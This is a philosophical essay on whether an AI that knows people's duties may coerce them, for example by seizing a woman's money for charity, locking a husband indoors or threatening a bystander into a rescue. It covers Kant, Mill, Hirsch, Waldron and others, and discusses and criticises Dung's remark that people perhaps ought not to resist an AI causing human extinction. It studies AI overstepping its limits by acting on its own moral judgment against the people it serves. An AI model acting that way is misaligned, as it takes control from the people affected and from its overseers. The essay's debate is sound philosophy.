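This ground may not be good enough. If the woman owes the state something because it protects her property, that seems to cover the cost of police and courts, but not the cost of feeding other people. A defender of Kant could fill the gap by considering property from the position of the poor. The law forbids a starving man to take bread that belongs to someone else, yet he is supposed to be one of the people whose common will made that law. He could hardly join in willing a law that left his survival to his neighbours'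 goodwill. On this argument, relief of the poor is a condition of anyone's having property by right, so the woman never had an unconditional claim to all her money.

With that addition, the tax is consistent with Kant's rule that only duties of right may be coerced. But it shows that the rule permits more compulsion inside a state than the argument from freedom suggests. The drowning child is also a member of society who cannot preserve herself, so a legislature could cite the same common will to support a law requiring easy rescues. Like Smith, Kant lets a government compel some help that neighbours may not force from one another.

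None of this justifies an AI that acts on its own in *Giving*. The woman does not hold her property under the AI's protection, and the AI does not represent a common will to which she belongs. Even if it took exactly what a just tax would have taken, Kant's reason for the tax would not apply.

### Whether right depends on morality

Everything so far relies on the claim that hindering someone's right action wrongs that person. Scholars disagree about what grounds this claim. Some, including Allen Wood, Thomas Pogge and Arthur Ripstein, read Kant's doctrine of right as independent of his moral theory. If having a right and having the authority to coerce are the same thing, as step 7 says, then the authority to coerce seems to follow from the concept of a right, without appeal to the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morality, which requires people to act only on maxims that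 could be universal laws. In a passage that Hirsch quotes, Ripstein says that the entitlement to coerce is just the entitlement that others use their freedom consistently with one's own.

Guyer reports that Wood also argues from motives. A categorical imperative provides its own incentive, because a person who recognises it can act from respect for it. The incentive for right comes from the threat of force, so Wood infers that right cannot come from the categorical imperative. Guyer replies that people can also perform duties of right out of respect for the moral law, which suggests that the content of these duties is moral. He adds that Kant recognises only two kinds of practical reason, self-love and morality. Kant rejected Thomas Hobbes's attempt to found the state on self-love, which leaves morality as the only foundation.

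Hirsch makes another argument against the independent reading. Using force needs a justification only when it is used on a person who can claim not to be coerced, and not when it is used on a stone. Hirsch traces this claim to Kant's view that persons, being morally autonomous, are ends in themselves whom no one may treat merely as means. Without that view, he argues, people have only prudent reasons to respect each other's freedom. Kant wrote that even a nation of devils could set up a working state if they were intelligent enough. Hirsch agrees, but thinks the devils would have no idea of obligation, and that a devil who broke the rules would be acting unwisely but not wronging anyone.

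Willaschek (2025), in *Kant on Moral Universality and the Normative Foundations of Right*, divides the dispute into whether right presupposes Kant's own account of morality and whether that account is enough to justify right. He concludes that it is not enough, because the idea of universal moral laws yields Kant's conception of right only when applied to individual rights that are already coercible. *Kant on Strict Right* takes a position between the camps. It grounds the authority to coerce in the categorical imperative, but attributes that authority to the way juridical obligations, unlike ethical ones, relate one person to another.

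Each reading has an advantage and a drawback for the woman in *Giving*. If right is independent of ethics, so is her claim against the AI, and the AI cannot defeat it by proving that she ought to give. But she then needs a reason from outside ethics why the AI should respect her claim. Mutual advantage is a poor one, because an AI powerful enough to enforce morality may have little to fear from people and little to gain from bargaining with them. Hirsch's objection to the independent reading is therefore more serious here than among human beings, who are all vulnerable to one another.

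If right depends on morality, her claim binds any agent that morality binds. (An intelligent AI without moral autonomy would be like the devils. On Hirsch's reading, it could not breach an obligation to her, but she would not need a justification for using force against it.) But her claim then comes from the same source as her duty to give, which raises the question of why morality would protect a choice it condemns. Guyer's account suggests an answer. He derives the innate right from the duty to treat humanity as an end, and "humanity" here means the capacity to set ends for oneself, which the woman exercises whether she chooses well or badly. Hirsch's account gives the opponent more support, since he holds that the moral law also limits the personality it protects, and argues that Kant's premises allow more coercion than Kant admitted.

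## The view that no one is wronged by being made to do a duty

According to Kant's argument from freedom, the woman in *Giving* has a complaint against the AI even though she ought to give. Many people will find this odd, because if she ought to give the money, she seems to lose only the chance to do wrong when the AI takes it. Mill thought that people have no complaint when others make them do their duty, and he built this into his account of what a duty is.

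### Mill on exacting a duty

In chapter 5 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill argues that wrong acts deserve punishment, unlike acts that are merely unwise or unadmirable. He thinks we call an act wrong only if we believe that whoever does it ought to suffer for it in some way, if not by law, then through other people's opinion or, failing that, their own conscience. On his view, we want others to compel people to do what we think is a duty, but only to persuade them to do what we merely admire.

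Mill compares duty to a debt. A creditor may have good reasons not to collect, but he does the debtor no wrong by collecting, and Mill thinks the same holds for duty "in every one of its forms". He writes that we would be glad to see just conduct enforced in the smallest details if we were not afraid, with reason, of giving the magistrate such unlimited power. An AI that people could trust with that power would remove this obstacle.

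Mill keeps the old division between perfect and imperfect duties but uses it differently. For him, a duty is one of justice if some particular person has a right to its performance. Paying debts and keeping promises are duties of justice, and so, he says in passing, is gratitude. Beneficence is not, because we owe it to no definite person and at no prescribed time. Grotius inferred from the lack of a right-holder that nobody may exact charity, whereas Mill infers only that no particular person can demand it. So on Mill's view, no poor person in *Giving* has a right to the woman's money, but she has no complaint if someone exacts it.

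This argument is weaker than it looks, because Mill's three kinds of punishment are very different. If a woman lies awake feeling guilty about neglecting an old friend, nobody has used force on her. If "exacting" a duty can mean only this, Mill may be right that people can exact every duty, but it does not follow that they may use force. If exacting means using force, his claim about the word "duty" is doubtful, because his evidence is how people talk, and many people call gratitude a duty while denying that anyone may force it. In *Enforcing Morality* (2023), the philosopher Steven Wall mentions a softer version of Mill's idea, on which an act is wrong if others may fittingly hold the person to account for it, for example by blaming him. That version is easier to accept, but a person can deserve blame even when nobody may use force on him.

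### How this fits the harm principle

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) seems at first to take the opposite view. Its first chapter states what philosophers now call the harm principle, that people may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. Mill adds that others may not compel a man to do something merely because they think it would be "wise, or even right". He means the principle to limit the pressure of public opinion as well as legal penalties.

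Mill makes the two books consistent by counting as duties only things that affect other people. He says that what people call duties to ourselves are not socially obligatory unless circumstances also make them duties to others. If a man wastes his money, others may think him a fool and avoid his company, but they may not punish him. If he then cannot pay his creditors or bring up his children, others may punish him for failing them, but not for the extravagance, since he would have wronged them just as much by putting the money into a prudent investment. So Mill can say both that every duty may be exacted and that power may be used only to prevent harm. Wall observes that this makes it true by definition that only the morality of right and wrong is enforceable. Someone who believes, as Kant did, that people have real duties to themselves will find no argument in Mill for enforcing those duties.

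Mill counts harm by inaction as harm. In *Introductory*, his examples of what society may compel include giving evidence in court, sharing in the common defence and saving a fellow creature's life. He therefore disagrees with Smith about the passer-by in *Pond*. But he says that compelling people to prevent evil calls for much more caution than stopping them from doing it.

In *Affair*, the husband is about to break faith with his wife, which Mill counts as an injustice. Mill thinks society has jurisdiction over conduct that damages someone else's interests, and that the only remaining question is whether interfering would do more good than harm. It might not, he says, because the person may behave better when left to his own discretion, or because trying to control him may cause worse evils than it prevents. Whether either reason applies depends on the facts of the case. If the AI knows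 that this husband will not behave better when left alone, and that locking the door will do no wider damage, Mill's account gives the husband no grounds to object.

Mill's own theory may give the husband grounds for complaint, however. Mill disclaims any appeal to abstract rights and makes utility the final test of every moral question, so whether the husband has a complaint must also depend on utility. Perhaps people live better in the long run if each has an area of life, marriage included, in which others may argue but not use force. If so, utility supports giving the husband a claim against the locked door, just as it supports giving people claims to their property. Mill says it is "clearly understood" that the person with the duty cannot complain, but he does not explain why utility would never favour letting him complain.

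### Wall on the moral environment

Wall defends enforcement by considering what governments are for. He uses "enforcement" broadly, to cover incentives as well as penalties. A state that subsidises opera or gives tax relief on charitable gifts is enforcing morality in his sense, though it forces nobody to do anything. But he also defends enforcement by criminal law.

Liberals often say that the law should enforce only *narrow* morality, which covers duties to others, such as not killing or deceiving them. Wall thinks it may also enforce *broad* morality, which includes ideals of character, duties to oneself and the value of things like art and nature. His project, "ethical environmentalism", is a deliberate effort to improve the features of a society that matter morally and affect nearly everyone in it. Arneson (2025), in a review of Wall's *Enforcing Morality*, sets out the basic argument.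 The state may legitimately advance the common good, and a society's ethical environment is an important part of that good, so the state may legitimately improve that environment.

Wall also doubts that narrow morality can be separated from the rest of morality, and Arneson illustrates the point with drug laws. Prudent people only lose from a ban on heroin, because they would use it only when it did them good. Imprudent people gain from the ban, and they tend to have worse lives. If fairness favours those who are worse off, we may owe imprudent people the ban. But we cannot know this without some view of which lives are worth living, and such a view belongs to broad morality.

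Wall goes further and lets the state prevent some acts that are wrong in themselves, even if everyone affected consents. One possible example is a gladiatorial contest in which both fighters freely agree to fight to the death. Arneson is unconvinced. He suspects that what we owe each other depends entirely on benefits, harms and their fair distribution. If so, the contest is wrong only if one of these makes it wrong.

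Wall wants the law to enforce the correct morality, whether or not most people accept it. An AI that is right about morality fits this part of the theory well. Lord Devlin, a British judge, argued in the debate over a 1957 report on decriminalising gay sex that a society may enforce its shared morality to hold itself together. Wall replies that a slave-owning society would then have a right to uphold slavery.

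Yet Wall does not hold that every duty is enforceable. In the chapter *Rights to Do Wrongs* (2023), he rejects the view, close to Kant's, that only other people's equal liberty can justify restricting someone's liberty. But he defends some rights to do wrong, based partly on the value of accommodation and partly on the way rights nest within one another, and he thinks that ethical environmentalism must respect them. In *Pragmatism and the Perils of Enforcement* (2023), he adds practical reasons to limit enforcement, including the danger of making too many things crimes and the deep disagreement about morality in modern societies.

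His basic argument also leaves open whether a person has a complaint when the state coerces her. A government may be justified in knocking down a house to build a road, but it owes the owner compensation because she had a claim to the house. Similarly, the common good might justify forcing someone to do a duty even if she still has a complaint.

### Hirsch on forbidden acts

Hirsch (2025), in *Legal Coercion as a Moral Problem?*, argues that some people who are stopped by force have no grievance. He thinks that philosophers who ask when one person may coerce another should instead ask when people have a claim not to be coerced, because force needs to be justified only to someone who has such a claim. His argument is roughly as follows.

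1. Using force on a person wrongs him only if it violates a claim of his.
2. People have claims against force because they are moral persons, whom no one may treat merely as means.
3. The moral laws that give people this status also limit it, so an outward act that breaches a perfect duty is not an exercise of it.
4. So physically stopping such an act violates no claim.
5. A person may resist interference only if it wrongs him.
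6. So a person whom others physically stop from doing such an act may not resist.

Hirsch's simplest example is pushing away the arm of someone who is trying to hit you, which Kant would also allow. But Kant let people enforce only duties owed to others, and Hirsch finds no reason for this restriction in Kant's premises. Kant also recognised perfect duties to oneself, such as the duty not to kill oneself. If a rescuer grabs the arm of a man who is about to kill himself, Hirsch argues, the man could rightfully resist only if he had a right to kill himself, and he has none. Hirsch thinks that giving him this right would allow and forbid the same act. He admits that Kant did not intend this conclusion.

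The argument supports physical force but not threats. The man owes it to himself, not to the rescuer, to stay alive, so the rescuer has no standing to order him to live or to threaten him if he refuses. But according to Hirsch, the rescuer needs no authority over the man to hold his arm. Holding it is consistent with everyone's freedom under a universal law, so it falls within the rescuer's own innate right to freedom. The man would violate that right by struggling, so strictly speaking the rescuer is enforcing his own right rather than the man's duty.

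This gives an AI an answer to the objection that other people's duties are none of its business, but only if the AI is a person with an innate right. If it is more like Kant's devils, the husband in *Affair* owes it no tolerance. He and the AI would then be like Hohfeld's man and the owners of the shrimp salad. The AI could lock the door and he could break the lock without either wronging the other, although he would still wrong his wife by going out to meet his lover.

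Hirsch's argument applies to two of the four cases, *Assault* and *Affair*. In *Affair*, the husband's promise creates a perfect duty, leaving the house is an outward act, and a lock is a physical obstacle. So the argument gives the AI its best support in *Affair*, where many people will find its interference most objectionable.

The argument does not extend to *Pond*, where the AI uses a threat. The AI could instead block the passer-by's path, but that would only keep him on the bank while the child drowned. Nor does the argument extend to *Giving*. The woman's duty to help is imperfect, and she could give to another cause next month, so keeping this particular money tonight is not a forbidden act that the AI could stop. If she were about to spend the last money she could ever spare, and spending it would be wrong, the AI could perhaps stop the purchase, but the money would stay in her account.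 To send it to strangers, the AI would have to use her property for ends that are not hers.

An AI that relied on Hirsch could therefore stop much wrongdoing, including every breach of promise that is an outward act, but it could not make people do everything they ought to do.

### Dung's remark about extinction

The idea that people should not resist an agent that is morally right also appears, in an extreme form, in the philosophy of AI. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung argues that an AI far more intelligent than humans could still have bad goals. Dung adds in a footnote that an AI with morally adequate goals might cause human extinction if extinction were morally good, but that in that case "we probably ought not to resist it". Dung's summary of the paper says the same, with "arguably" in place of "probably". Dung does not argue for this claim in either place,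 and nothing else in the paper depends on it.

An argument for the remark would need at least three premises.

1. Human extinction would be the best outcome.
2. An AI may bring about the best outcome even by ending the lives of people who have done nothing to lose their claim to live.
3. People ought not to obstruct the best outcome, even to save themselves and their children.

The footnote supposes something like the first, since it describes extinction only as good. The summary comes close to assuming the second as well, because it refers to "the morally best thing to do". Someone who thinks that only consequences matter can accept all three, but anyone who thinks that people have claims against being killed for the greater good will reject the second. The third is doubtful even if the second is true, because many people believe that a person may defend her own life at some cost to the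 overall good.

Neither Mill's argument nor Hirsch's can fill these gaps, because both are about people who neglect a duty or are about to breach one, and a family eating breakfast is doing neither. Unless people have a duty to let humanity die out, an AI that kills them is not making them do their duty. Even if Dung is right that they ought not to resist, some will, and the AI will have to overpower them. We could conclude that it does not wrong them only if we assumed that people have no claim against being stopped from doing what they ought not to do.

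### From "she may not do it" to "others may stop her"

Philosophers who believe in a right to do wrong reject the assumption that no one is wronged by being made to do a duty. Mill treats it as part of the meaning of duty. Hirsch thinks that denying it leads to a contradiction, but overlooks Hohfeld's distinction between a claim and a liberty. If the husband in *Affair* has a claim against being locked in, the AI has a duty not to lock him in, and he still has a duty to stay at home. Both can do their duty at once.

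So the step needs its own argument. The best one may start from what such a claim would protect. A claim against being hit protects a person's body, but nobody has a legitimate interest in hitting other people. The man in *Assault* seems to have no claim to land his blow, not even a small one that his neighbour's safety outweighs. The obvious explanation is that he ought not to hit anyone. If that is enough to remove his protection, it should be enough to remove the husband's.

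But *Assault* has another explanation. The man is about to violate his neighbour's claim, and people may defend their own claims or one another's. To test whether an act's wrongness is enough by itself, we need cases that this explanation does not cover, such as lying. Kant treated lying as a breach of a perfect duty to oneself, yet he also counted lies that deprive no one of what is theirs as part of a person's innate freedom. If someone at a party boasts falsely about his war record, Hirsch's reasoning implies that another guest may clap a hand over his mouth, and that the boaster wrongs that guest if he pushes the hand away. Hirsch could accept this, but few other people would.

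Hohfeld's salad provides a second test. A man has promised an acquaintance never to eat the salad and is about to eat it when a stranger takes the fork out of his hand. The acquaintance might be entitled to do that, but it is hard to see why the stranger would be. *Kant on Strict Right* traces the authority to coerce to the relation between the person who owes something and the person he owes it to. The stranger is not part of that relation, so on this account he has no authority to take the fork, however wrong it is to eat the salad.

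Moreover, force affects a person's body or property as well as his act. Suppose the stranger could stop the man eating only by breaking his wrist. That would surely wrong him, so he must keep some claim over his body even while he breaks his promise. But then the stranger also needs a justification for merely gripping the wrist. The wrongness of eating the salad cannot be the whole justification, because it is equally wrong in both cases. The justification must also depend on how much harm the man would do, and to whom. Hirsch says that wrongdoers lose their protection only so far as they are doing wrong, but this limit does not rule out breaking the wrist if nothing gentler would work.

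Weighing harms this way is not enough to defend the husband, because a locked door hurts him very little and what he is about to do may hurt his wife a great deal. His defenders need a reason to think that some choices are his to make even when he makes them wrongly, and that reason must not also protect the man in *Assault*.

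## The view that people may have a right to act wrongly

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, argued in *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981) that people have a right to make some choices without interference, even when they choose wrongly. *Subjectivity and Fallibility in the Instrumental and Epistemic Defenses* (Wright, 2009) lists Waldron's examples of such wrong choices: a lottery winner gives nothing to charity, someone works for an organisation with racist leanings, an athlete takes part in a racially segregated competition, a campaign worker manipulates simple-minded voters, and a man is rude in a railway carriage.

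This is not a contradiction, because the right is a claim in Hohfeld's sense and not a liberty. Gomez (2024), in *The Defeasibility of Rights*, explains that on this view a right gives others a reason not to interfere but gives its holder no reason to act. If the lottery winner says "I have a right to spend it", she has answered someone who is trying to take her money, but not someone who asks why she gives none of it away.

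According to a Pomona College outline of the article, Waldron denied that the puzzle could be removed by treating either the right or the wrong as only "prima facie", meaning that it seems to be there until we look more closely. His reason was that his examples seem to involve real rights to do things that are really wrong. After we have thought about her case, the lottery winner still looks mean and the money still looks like hers.

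The idea is older than Waldron. Mautner (1993) finds it in Francis Hutcheson, who became professor of moral philosophy at Glasgow in 1730. Hutcheson gave the example of a rich miser who calls in a loan from a hard-working poor tradesman. The miser acts badly, but Hutcheson held that he has an "external right" to the money, which nobody may resist by force. He thought that denying creditors in general the power to call in loans would do more harm than misers do by using it.

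Waldron's examples do not all support him equally well. Pomona College's *Rights to Do Wrong*, a set of class notes, reports a student's objection that a right not to be bludgeoned while saying racist things is different from a right to say them. The same objection applies to the rude man. Nobody may wrestle him to the floor, but perhaps only because violence is out of proportion to rudeness. The lottery winner's case is harder to explain this way. An AI could move her money without touching her, and the money might do a great deal of good. If she still has a complaint, it must be about who decides how the money is used.

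### Whether rights must cover some wrong acts

Hohfeld's scheme allows for a right to do wrong, and Waldron argued that there must be such a right, given what rights are for. Wright presents Waldron's argument roughly as follows.

1. Every act is morally required, morally wrong or morally indifferent.
2. When one option is required, every alternative to it is wrong, including those that would otherwise have been indifferent.
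3. So if rights covered no wrong acts, a person who faced a moral requirement would have a right only to comply with it, which leaves her nothing to choose.
4. Where morality requires nothing, she would have a right to choose, but only among indifferent acts, which Waldron calls "the banalities and trivia of human life".
5. Rights exist to protect the choices by which people decide how to live and what sort of person to be.
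6. So rights must cover some wrong acts.

Muñoz, in *The Right to Do Wrong*, compares the choices left in step 4 to a choice between chocolate and vanilla ice cream.

Steps 1 and 4 are weak. Wright objects that step 1 leaves out acts we have some moral reason but no duty to do, such as being polite to strangers. Someone who passes up such an act does nothing wrong, so step 2 fails for these acts. Wright also denies that morally indifferent choices are always trivial. A woman choosing between becoming a philosopher and joining the family business may do nothing wrong either way, but she will hardly think the decision trivial.

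Bolinger (2017), in *Revisiting the right to do wrong*, uses both points to build a general case against Waldron and his defenders. People can develop their characters by choosing among permissible acts, as long as some are morally better than others. They can also shape their lives by choosing among morally indifferent options, as long as the options differ enough in other ways. If an AI prevented a person from ever acting wrongly, she could still choose her work, friends and religion, and decide whether to give more than she had to. These choices matter far more than a choice of ice cream, so step 4 fails as it stands.

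William Galston criticised Waldron's argument in 1983. According to Gomez, Waldron's reply clarified the claim that rights help people develop as moral agents by protecting their discretion. Herstein (2012), in *Defending the right to do wrong*, defends a more modest version of that claim. He argues that people need some protected choice to do wrong if they are to shape themselves as moral agents. He concedes that critics may have shown that this reason is weaker, or applies less often, than its defenders thought, but he holds that it sometimes succeeds.

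Bolinger would reply to Herstein that a person can make herself generous by giving more than she must. This reply works for generosity, but less well for fidelity or honesty, which consist largely in doing what one is required to do. If an AI stopped every lie and every affair, people could still choose to be unusually kind, but they could no longer choose whether to be honest or faithful. Herstein's argument also depends on how much that choice is worth.

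Enoch (2002), in *A right to violate one's duty*, argues that anyone who takes moral rights seriously has to accept that these rights sometimes protect wrong acts. The argument has some force, because people mostly appeal to their rights when others disapprove of what they are doing. An opponent could reply that we appeal to rights against disapproving people because they are so often mistaken. If that were the only reason, rights would have to protect only acts that are wrongly condemned, so they would not have to protect an act that an AI correctly condemns.

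### Rights as protection against mistakes

Another part of Waldron's argument does not depend on sorting acts into three classes. He observes that we usually defend rights at a general level and then apply them to particular acts. For example, we defend free expression because it helps people find out the truth and direct their own lives. A woman who joins a racist group and stops listening to anyone else may gain neither benefit from her speech, but she is still exercising the general right, so others may not silence her.

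Wright asks why the general right should settle the matter. If free expression matters because it helps people to direct their lives, and this woman's speech does not help her to do so, we might as well ignore the rule and consider its purpose directly. Wright thinks that Waldron never explains why we shouldn't, and offers an explanation based on human limitations. Someone who marches with racists might meet frightened children and change her mind, or she might come home more fervent than before. The lottery winner, if forced to give, might discover compassion or just feel resentful. Other people can seldom predict which will happen, and those who say they are interfering for someone's own good are often rationalising their distaste. Wright concludes that it is better to decide in advance which whole classes of choice to leave alone, but allows that an omniscient and benevolent God might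 know exactly when to interfere.

An AI could know that the lottery winner ought to give without being omniscient, so it might not know whether force would make her kinder. But Wright's argument applies only to someone who interferes for a person's own good or claims that interfering will not damage that person's autonomy. An AI that takes the winner's money because other people are hungry can admit that taking it may leave her bitter.

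Bolinger's explanation of why people believe in a right to do wrong causes more trouble for Waldron. Bolinger traces the belief to a principle of caution, which reflects a difference between the risk of wrongly interfering and the risk of holding back. As Gomez notes, people who followed such a principle would behave almost exactly as if there were a right to do wrong. An AI that followed it might not. If the main risk of interfering is that the act was not wrong after all, an AI that is right about people's duties does not run that risk, and the lottery winner loses her protection. On this explanation, she never had a claim to spend the money wrongly and was protected only because other people doubted whether she was doing so.

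Voting is a good test of whether caution alone explains why people should be left to act wrongly. Suppose a citizen votes out of spite for a party that she knows to be vicious, and an AI changes her ballot to the one she ought to have cast. The AI is right about her duty and has not hurt her physically, but it seems to have stolen her vote. According to Gomez, Bolinger accepts that people should not interfere with a vote for a party with an immoral platform, but thinks that interfering would breach a duty to the body politic rather than violate the individual voter's right. That is hard to believe when the AI has changed only one ballot. The other citizens may all have reason to object, but the woman whose ballot it was surely has a complaint that they lack.

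So people probably have at least one right to act wrongly that would hold even if whoever interfered were infallible. But this right may not extend far beyond voting. We give people votes so that they can decide together when they disagree about what is best, and an AI that corrected their ballots would be deciding for them. Anyone who thinks a similar right protects the woman in *Giving* or the husband in *Affair* has to show that money and marriage are like voting in this respect.

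### Which wrongs such a right could cover

Nobody can have a right to do every wrong act. If people had such a right, an AI with the same rights as a person would also have a right to wrongly take the lottery winner's money. She would have a claim that it not interfere with her, and it would have a claim that nobody stop it from interfering. Wright concludes that a fully general right to do wrong contradicts itself, and that a defender must at least exclude acts that violate other people's rights. With that limit, Waldron's view gives the man in *Assault* no protection when the AI restrains him, because the neighbour has a claim against being hit.

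Leaving out violations of other people's rights also answers a worry about Waldron's appeal to general rights. The man in *Assault* could claim a general right to move his arms as he likes, and we would reply that this right does not cover hitting his neighbour. Someone who wants to enforce charity could similarly say that the right to spend one's money does not cover neglecting one's duties to the poor. Waldron needs a reason to accept the first limit and reject the second. The obvious reason is that the neighbour has a claim against being hit, while the poor have no claim to the money.

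Philosophers disagree about whether people in need have a claim to be helped. If people in need have no such claim, the woman in *Giving* is in the same position as Waldron's lottery winner, and his view protects her. Otherwise, she needs some other defence.

*Affair* is a harder case because the wife clearly has a claim to her husband's fidelity. If a right to do wrong never covers the violation of someone else's claim, it does not cover him. But that rule may be too strict for Waldron's own examples. The voters whom the campaign worker manipulates have a good complaint against him, and the other passengers may have one against the rude man. Waldron could say that the right excludes only violations of *enforceable* claims. The right could then cover the husband, but the argument would be circular, because we wanted to know whether the wife's claim is enforceable.

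Gerhard Øverland draws the limit differently. According to Gomez, he thinks people can have a right to do wrong only when they breach a special duty, which arises from a particular relationship. When they breach a general duty, which they owe to people regardless of relationship, he thinks their autonomy never outweighs the burden on the victims. A husband's duty of fidelity is special, so Øverland's view allows for a right to breach it in *Affair*. The duty to help strangers looks general, so the woman in *Giving* would have no right to breach it.

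Callaghan (2022), in *A Revision on Waldron's Autonomy Defense of Moral Rights*, comes close to reversing these results. He replaces Waldron's three classes of act with two, according to whether people can reasonably disagree about an act's morality. In his view, rights protect acts that people can reasonably disagree about, and nobody has a right to do something unquestionably wrong. People can reasonably disagree about how much a well-off woman should give, and when. It is much harder to reasonably defend a man who has promised to be faithful and is on his way to meet his lover. So Callaghan's test seems to protect the woman but not the man.

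Callaghan's test would also give people an unusual protection against an AI that is always right. Even if the AI knows exactly how much the woman ought to give, people who cannot follow its reasoning may still reasonably disagree with it. But the more often it proved right, the less reasonable continued disagreement would be, so the test might protect fewer choices as the AI's reputation grew. Someone who believes the woman has a right to spend her money badly would hardly expect that right to depend on the AI's track record.

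Waldron's ground for rights gives the husband some support, because few choices shape a life more than those about sex and marriage. He has made a promise, but a promise can create a duty without permitting every means of enforcing it. Courts will generally make a singer who breaks her contract pay damages, but they will not make her sing. They have sometimes forbidden her to sing for a rival, though, which is closer to what the AI does when it locks the husband's door. Waldron can therefore explain why the husband's choice matters, but not why he still has a claim to make it despite his wife's claim to his fidelity.

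### Rights against punishment, blocking and criticism

A person may have a right against one response to her wrongdoing but not against another. Herstein (2014), in *A legal right to do legal wrong*, uses diplomatic immunity to illustrate a right against liability for breaching a duty. A diplomat who drives drunk breaks the local law, but the local courts cannot punish him. He has no similar right, at least morally, against being stopped from driving, since a fellow party guest may surely hide his car keys.

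The husband might instead have a right against being blocked but not against being punished. The AI would then have to leave the door unlocked but could fine him the next morning. If he knew about the fine beforehand, however, it would work as a threat, and a large enough fine would keep him at home as effectively as the lock. A right against coercion therefore has to cover penalties the AI announces in advance as well as physical obstacles. A penalty he had no reason to expect would not coerce him, though it might wrong him for other reasons.

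Criticism is different, because Waldron's view presupposes that others may judge the act to be wrong and say so. The AI may tell the lottery winner that she is being mean, and the husband's friends may stop inviting him to dinner. On the view in the Pomona notes, others may even talk over a racist speaker so that she can't be heard, though that looks more like blocking than criticism. An AI could also criticize someone so persistently that it coerced her. If it reproached the lottery winner every time she bought a cup of coffee, she might give her money away just to get some peace, even though the AI had not interfered with her bank account.

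A right against coercion need not be absolute. Gomez thinks there is no separate right to do wrong, only ordinary rights that sometimes cover wrong acts and that other considerations can override. He treats a right as a set of default rules, which hold unless something in the case defeats them. "Birds fly" is such a rule, since we still accept it after learning about penguins. A right to free speech includes a rule that people may speak or stay silent as they choose, and a rule that others may not interfere. If a man calls a stranger across the street by a slur, the moral rule against insulting people can defeat the rule that he may speak as he chooses without defeating the rule against interference. If someone is about to shout "Fire!" in a small, crowded room for no good reason, the danger of a panic can defeat both rules.

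For an AI, the difference between these cases matters more than whether we call the protection a right to do wrong. The man ought not to speak in either case, and the AI may know this, but it is the danger to other people that justifies stopping him in the crowded room. If Waldron or any of his successors is right, even conclusive proof that the woman in *Giving* ought to give does not by itself permit the AI to take her money. The AI would also have to show that the money was not hers to keep, or that other people's need was great enough to override her claim to it.

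## The view that duties to help may be enforced

Many people would let someone make the passer-by in *Pond*, who walks on while a child drowns, turn back. A right to do wrong, if people have one, might protect even him, but few would accept that. In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, Miller imagines a non-swimmer on a beach with a strong swimmer who looks on complacently while a bather drowns. Miller thinks she may threaten to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the sea unless he goes in. If he still refuses, she may toss in the lens to show that she is serious.

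The AI in *Pond* is in much the same position as the non-swimmer. Miller gives this permission to a third party who cannot carry out the rescue herself, so an AI that had a rescue boat should presumably send the boat. As an AI became better at helping people, it would have fewer occasions to force others to help them.

### What follows if the AI may force the passer-by

Anyone who agrees with Miller must reject Smith's view that equals may use force only against positive hurt. But they need not agree that the duty to rescue is enforceable, because justified force can still wrong the person forced. Perhaps the child has a claim to be rescued and the passer-by has no claim to be left alone, so forcing him does not wrong him. Or perhaps he keeps his claim but the child's life matters more. Then somebody would owe him something for being forced, just as a government owes compensation when it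 demolishes a house to build a road.

On either explanation, we need to know where compulsion stops. Peter Singer introduced the drowning child example in 1972 to argue that people in rich countries ought to give away much of what they have. Hunt (2021), in *The Legitimacy and Limits of Punishing “Bad Samaritans”*, lists some differences between the pond and a famine. The famine is far away, the donor does not see the victims, many other people could help, and no single donation makes a traceable difference to a particular child. Peter Unger has argued that none of these differences matters morally. If he is right, an AI that may force a man into the water may also empty the woman's bank account in *Giving*, because the next £100 could always help another child.

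Hunt considers two attempts to limit these demands. Liam Murphy holds that nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part. Hunt objects that someone who had already given his share could then ignore a man drowning in front of him. Garrett Cullity lets people keep what they need for a life with friendships and worthwhile projects, but Hunt worries that this would let the affluent go on living much as they do now.

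Both limit what people ought to do. The limit on what others may force them to do could be tighter, and Miller proposes a tighter one.

### The child's claim to an easy rescue

Miller argues that the child has a right to be rescued and that the passer-by has an enforceable duty to rescue her. Her need and the small sacrifice required to meet it explain why someone should help, but not why it must be him. Miller thinks the passer-by's closeness to her explains why he must, for three reasons. He is the only person who can save her. He has met her face to face, as a human being in desperate trouble. And people claim control over the space around them, for example by asking a stranger to stand further away, so they should accept some responsibility for harm that comes to others within it.

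The third reason looks strained, since a rescuer may have to swim a hundred yards, well beyond anyone's personal space. Miller replies that the space can stretch, as it does when someone being stalked demands that the stalker keep out of sight. His drone operator, who sees someone in danger through a camera and has the only drone in the area, is a harder case. Miller allows that the duty might apply to the operator, and that we might widen our idea of the duty if such cases became common.

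An AI could make such cases common by finding, for each well-off person, a particular child whom only that person's £500 would save in time, and putting the two on a video call. The woman in *Giving* would then be about as close to the child as the drone operator is to the person on his screen. Miller's other reason for keeping the duty narrow is that people are seldom near someone who needs rescuing, so enforcing the duty takes away little of their freedom. That would no longer be true if the AI arranged a call every evening. A defender of Miller should therefore say that others may not enforce demands to help once the demands come too often, however close the victims are. But then the rarity of rescues does more than closeness to justify enforcement.

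A bystander who refuses to help can increase what others may demand of him. Barry and Øverland suppose that a man ought to bear a burden of up to 10 units to save a drowning child, and could save her now by throwing a float, a burden of 1. He does nothing, and the current carries her into rough water, where the burden of saving her would be 15. They think it plausible that he must now bear the 15, since he is partly responsible for her worse position, and that others may use proportionate force to make him. One formula would add the difference between 10 and 1 to his original limit, raising it to 19. They find this too crude, because a man who could have saved her by pressing a button, but preferred to go on drinking his tea, should have to bear far more than 19. So an AI might be allowed to force him to enter the rough water even if it could not force a newcomer to do so.

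### Self-ownership

Libertarians would reject all of this. Their main argument runs as follows.

1. Each person owns his own body and labour as fully as anyone can own anything.
2. An owner may refuse to let others use what he owns, however badly they need it, unless he has agreed to let them or has wronged them.
3. Whoever forces a person to carry out a rescue uses that person's body and labour.
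4. So whoever forces an innocent bystander to carry out a rescue wrongs him.

Many libertarians extend the argument to what people earn by their labour, which would also protect the woman in *Giving*. Ashton (2009) reports in *Rescuing the Hero* that some defenders of the traditional American rule believe a legal duty to rescue would make a man a slave.

The comparison with slavery is not very convincing. A slave must do whatever his owner wants for as long as his owner wants it, while the passer-by gets wet for ten minutes and is then free to go. We can condemn slavery without believing that people own themselves as completely as step 1 says. Step 2 is also doubtful, even for ordinary property, and Grotius and Pufendorf rejected it in cases of desperate need.

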